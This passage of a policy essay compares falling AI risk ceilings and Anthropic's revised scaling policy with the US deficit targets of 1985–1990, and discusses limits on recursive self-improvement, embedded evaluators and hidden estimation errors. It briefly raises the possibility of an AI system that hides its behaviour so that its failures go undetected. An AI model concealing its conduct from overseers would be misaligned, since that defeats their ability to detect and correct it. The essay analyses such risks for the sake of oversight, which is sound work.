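If safeguards could not close the gap, the remaining remedy would be to stop training or withdraw models that people already use. Either step would cause more disruption each year as more businesses came to depend on the models. The sequester lost its credibility in much the same way by 1990. Even while Anthropic's policy still contained a commitment to pause, Williams and Freund thought the company was unlikely to do it. They also point out that the policy had an escape clause. The first version let the company loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a catastrophe. The second version extended this to any competitor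 about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Competition makes the threat of a pause less credible than the threat of a sequester was. When the government cut its own spending, no rival government took over its programs. A developer that pauses may lose customers and researchers to companies that continue, and the total risk may not fall. This was Anthropic's main argument for dropping the commitment. It is a good argument against a severe penalty that applies to one company, but a much weaker one against a law that covers every developer in a country, although foreign competitors would remain.

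A graduated penalty would be more credible. A developer slightly over the ceiling might have to wait some extra weeks before its next release, and one far over it might have to stop a training run. Reischauer made the same argument about the sequester. But a penalty mild enough for everyone to accept might be too mild when the risk was high.

### Revision by the parties it binds

Anthropic can change its policy even more easily than Congress could change the deficit targets, because it does not need an opposing party's votes or a President's signature. It rewrote the policy before it reached what it called "these higher levels", where the requirements would have been hardest to meet. Congress also raised its targets before the largest cuts took effect.

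Revisions can look small in any one year. The table shows what happens if someone postpones part of the invented schedule.

| Year | Original ceiling (%) | Postponed ceiling (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Total | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.2 |

Postponement raises no ceiling above the second year's level and raises the last one by only 0.2 percentage points, but it increases the total permitted risk by more than a third. Adding the yearly figures slightly overstates the chance of at least one catastrophe over the six years, which is 3.16 percent under the original schedule and 4.32 percent under the postponed one. The 1987 Act increased total permitted borrowing in the same way.

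The effects of postponing a limit are harder to reverse for risk than for deficits. The government could repay some of its debt from the surpluses of the late 1990s, but if a catastrophe occurs in the fourth year, a stricter ceiling in the seventh cannot undo it. Any revision to the ceilings should therefore state the cumulative risk it adds as well as the new yearly limits.

A law would take the decision away from the developers. Legislators would have less reason to loosen a limit on companies than a limit on their own spending. But they might still loosen it if it threatened jobs, investment or a lead over China, and the companies would try to influence them. Anthropic has already shared a draft AI bill with Congress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

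### Limits on actions

Amodei's proposals of November 2026 resemble the 1990 Act, because they mostly regulate what developers do instead of setting a limit on the resulting risk. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable, and outlines legislation with five principles:

- risk assessments that developers must carry out;
- outside testing and auditing;
- embedded evaluators, who would work inside the companies with access like that of employees;
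- speed limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement;
- pacing the frontier, which would include government power to block risky training.

The speed limit is the clearest example of a limit on actions. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. The Straits Times saw the shorter period as a sign of the pressure to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time, and that even a short one would stop a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

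An embedded evaluator could check this rule against computer logs without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. A favorable forecast would not shorten the wait. The penalty would not grow with past errors, since a developer that observed the rule this year would face the same rule next year. A government could also tighten the limit over time without relying on a risk estimate, by lengthening the wait on a schedule from 14 days to 30 and then 60.

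A company could still evade the rule by releasing many small upgrades, none of which counted as a much stronger model, or by claiming that a model was only checking code and not helping to build its successor. Legislators added exceptions to pay-as-you-go, and they might also add them here for national security or for keeping up with a competitor.

A more serious weakness of limits on actions is that a developer can obey all of them while the risk remains high, just as Congress could obey pay-as-you-go while the deficit remained high. If researchers discovered that an existing model could help amateurs build a biological weapon, a 60-day wait before training the next model would not make the existing one safer.

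Amodei's plan addresses this partly through risk assessments and the power to block training. Officials would again have to judge the estimates, but they would not have to compare each one with a number fixed years before. Another possibility is to require a set amount of safety work each year, much as Reischauer recommended a set amount of yearly savings. Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals that could serve as a starting point, although it does not consider them hard commitments. One goal was to launch ambitious security research projects, and Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it had launched them and set more detailed goals for them. The wording of such goals matters because a company can start a project on time without making its systems more secure.

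### Errors that stay hidden

Deficits are a limited guide to AI risk mainly because people could check an official deficit estimate against the actual deficit within about a year, while a risk estimate can be wrong for years without anyone noticing. A catastrophe that is unlikely in any given year will usually not happen that year, even if its probability is much higher than people think.

Under the invented schedule, six years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the risk had stayed within the original ceilings. The chance of six such years would be about 97 percent if the real risk equaled those ceilings, and about 72 percent if it were ten times as high every year. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely would, after six quiet years, assign a probability of only 57 percent to the lower risk.

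Short periods of safe use reveal even less about rare events. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) based its confidence partly on the weeks in which people had used the model without major incidents. This is reasonable evidence that the model did not often cause serious harm, but little evidence against a danger that might appear once in a thousand such periods.

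Even an error in an ordinary safeguard can go unnoticed for a long time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, describes a gap in the company's classifiers that went undiscovered for eleven months. Anthropic then gave its chemical and biological risk a worse rating, including for the earlier period. If a ceiling had been in force, the company might have appeared to comply for most of a year by relying on protection that was partly missing.

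Developers do get some warnings short of a catastrophe, such as the incidents that led OpenAI and Anthropic to slow their training in 2026. A government could require companies to report such incidents and revise their risk estimates afterward. But incidents reveal only the failures that people can detect, and a system that was good at hiding its behavior would produce fewer detectable failures.

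The deficit record therefore probably makes a falling risk ceiling look easier to enforce than it would be. Congress abandoned the deficit targets partly because the misses were large and public. With a risk ceiling, similarly optimistic estimates could make the policy appear successful, leaving no obvious reason to replace it.

### When a higher ceiling is justified

Developers can reply that a limit set years in advance should change when people learn more. Anthropic wrote its first policy when its models were essentially chat programs, and by 2026 they could browse the web, write software and carry out long tasks without supervision. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answered criticism from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin by defending the February rewrite as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also listed safety measures that had cost the company money, such as strict filters on biological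 questions and the delayed release of one model.

The reply is strong for capability thresholds. A threshold is a proxy for risk, so if researchers find that a capability is less dangerous than they feared, the company should move the threshold. Anthropic's changes were partly of this kind. In May 2026, it redefined one of its weapons thresholds to match the danger more closely.

The argument applies less often to a risk ceiling. If new evidence shows that a system is safer than people thought, the risk estimate falls, and the developer can meet the existing ceiling more easily. Better knowledge of the danger is therefore usually a reason to change the estimate, not the limit. Raising the limit makes sense when people learn that they would gain more than they thought by accepting more risk. If AI turned out to be the fastest way to cure a major disease, for example, a delay could lead to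 more deaths than a slightly higher ceiling would. A government might also have to adjust the ceiling after a change in estimating methods, so that it allowed the same real risk as before.

Difficulty meeting a ceiling is a different kind of reason to raise it. It was the main reason in 1987 and one of Anthropic's three in February 2026. It can still be a valid reason, because a limit that no one can meet may reduce risk less than a looser one that developers obey. But a schedule of falling ceilings is supposed to become hard to meet, so someone could give this reason every year. A government could require anyone who proposes a higher ceiling to publish the evidence for it and the cumulative risk it would add. An evaluator with no stake in the result would have to review both before the change takes effect.
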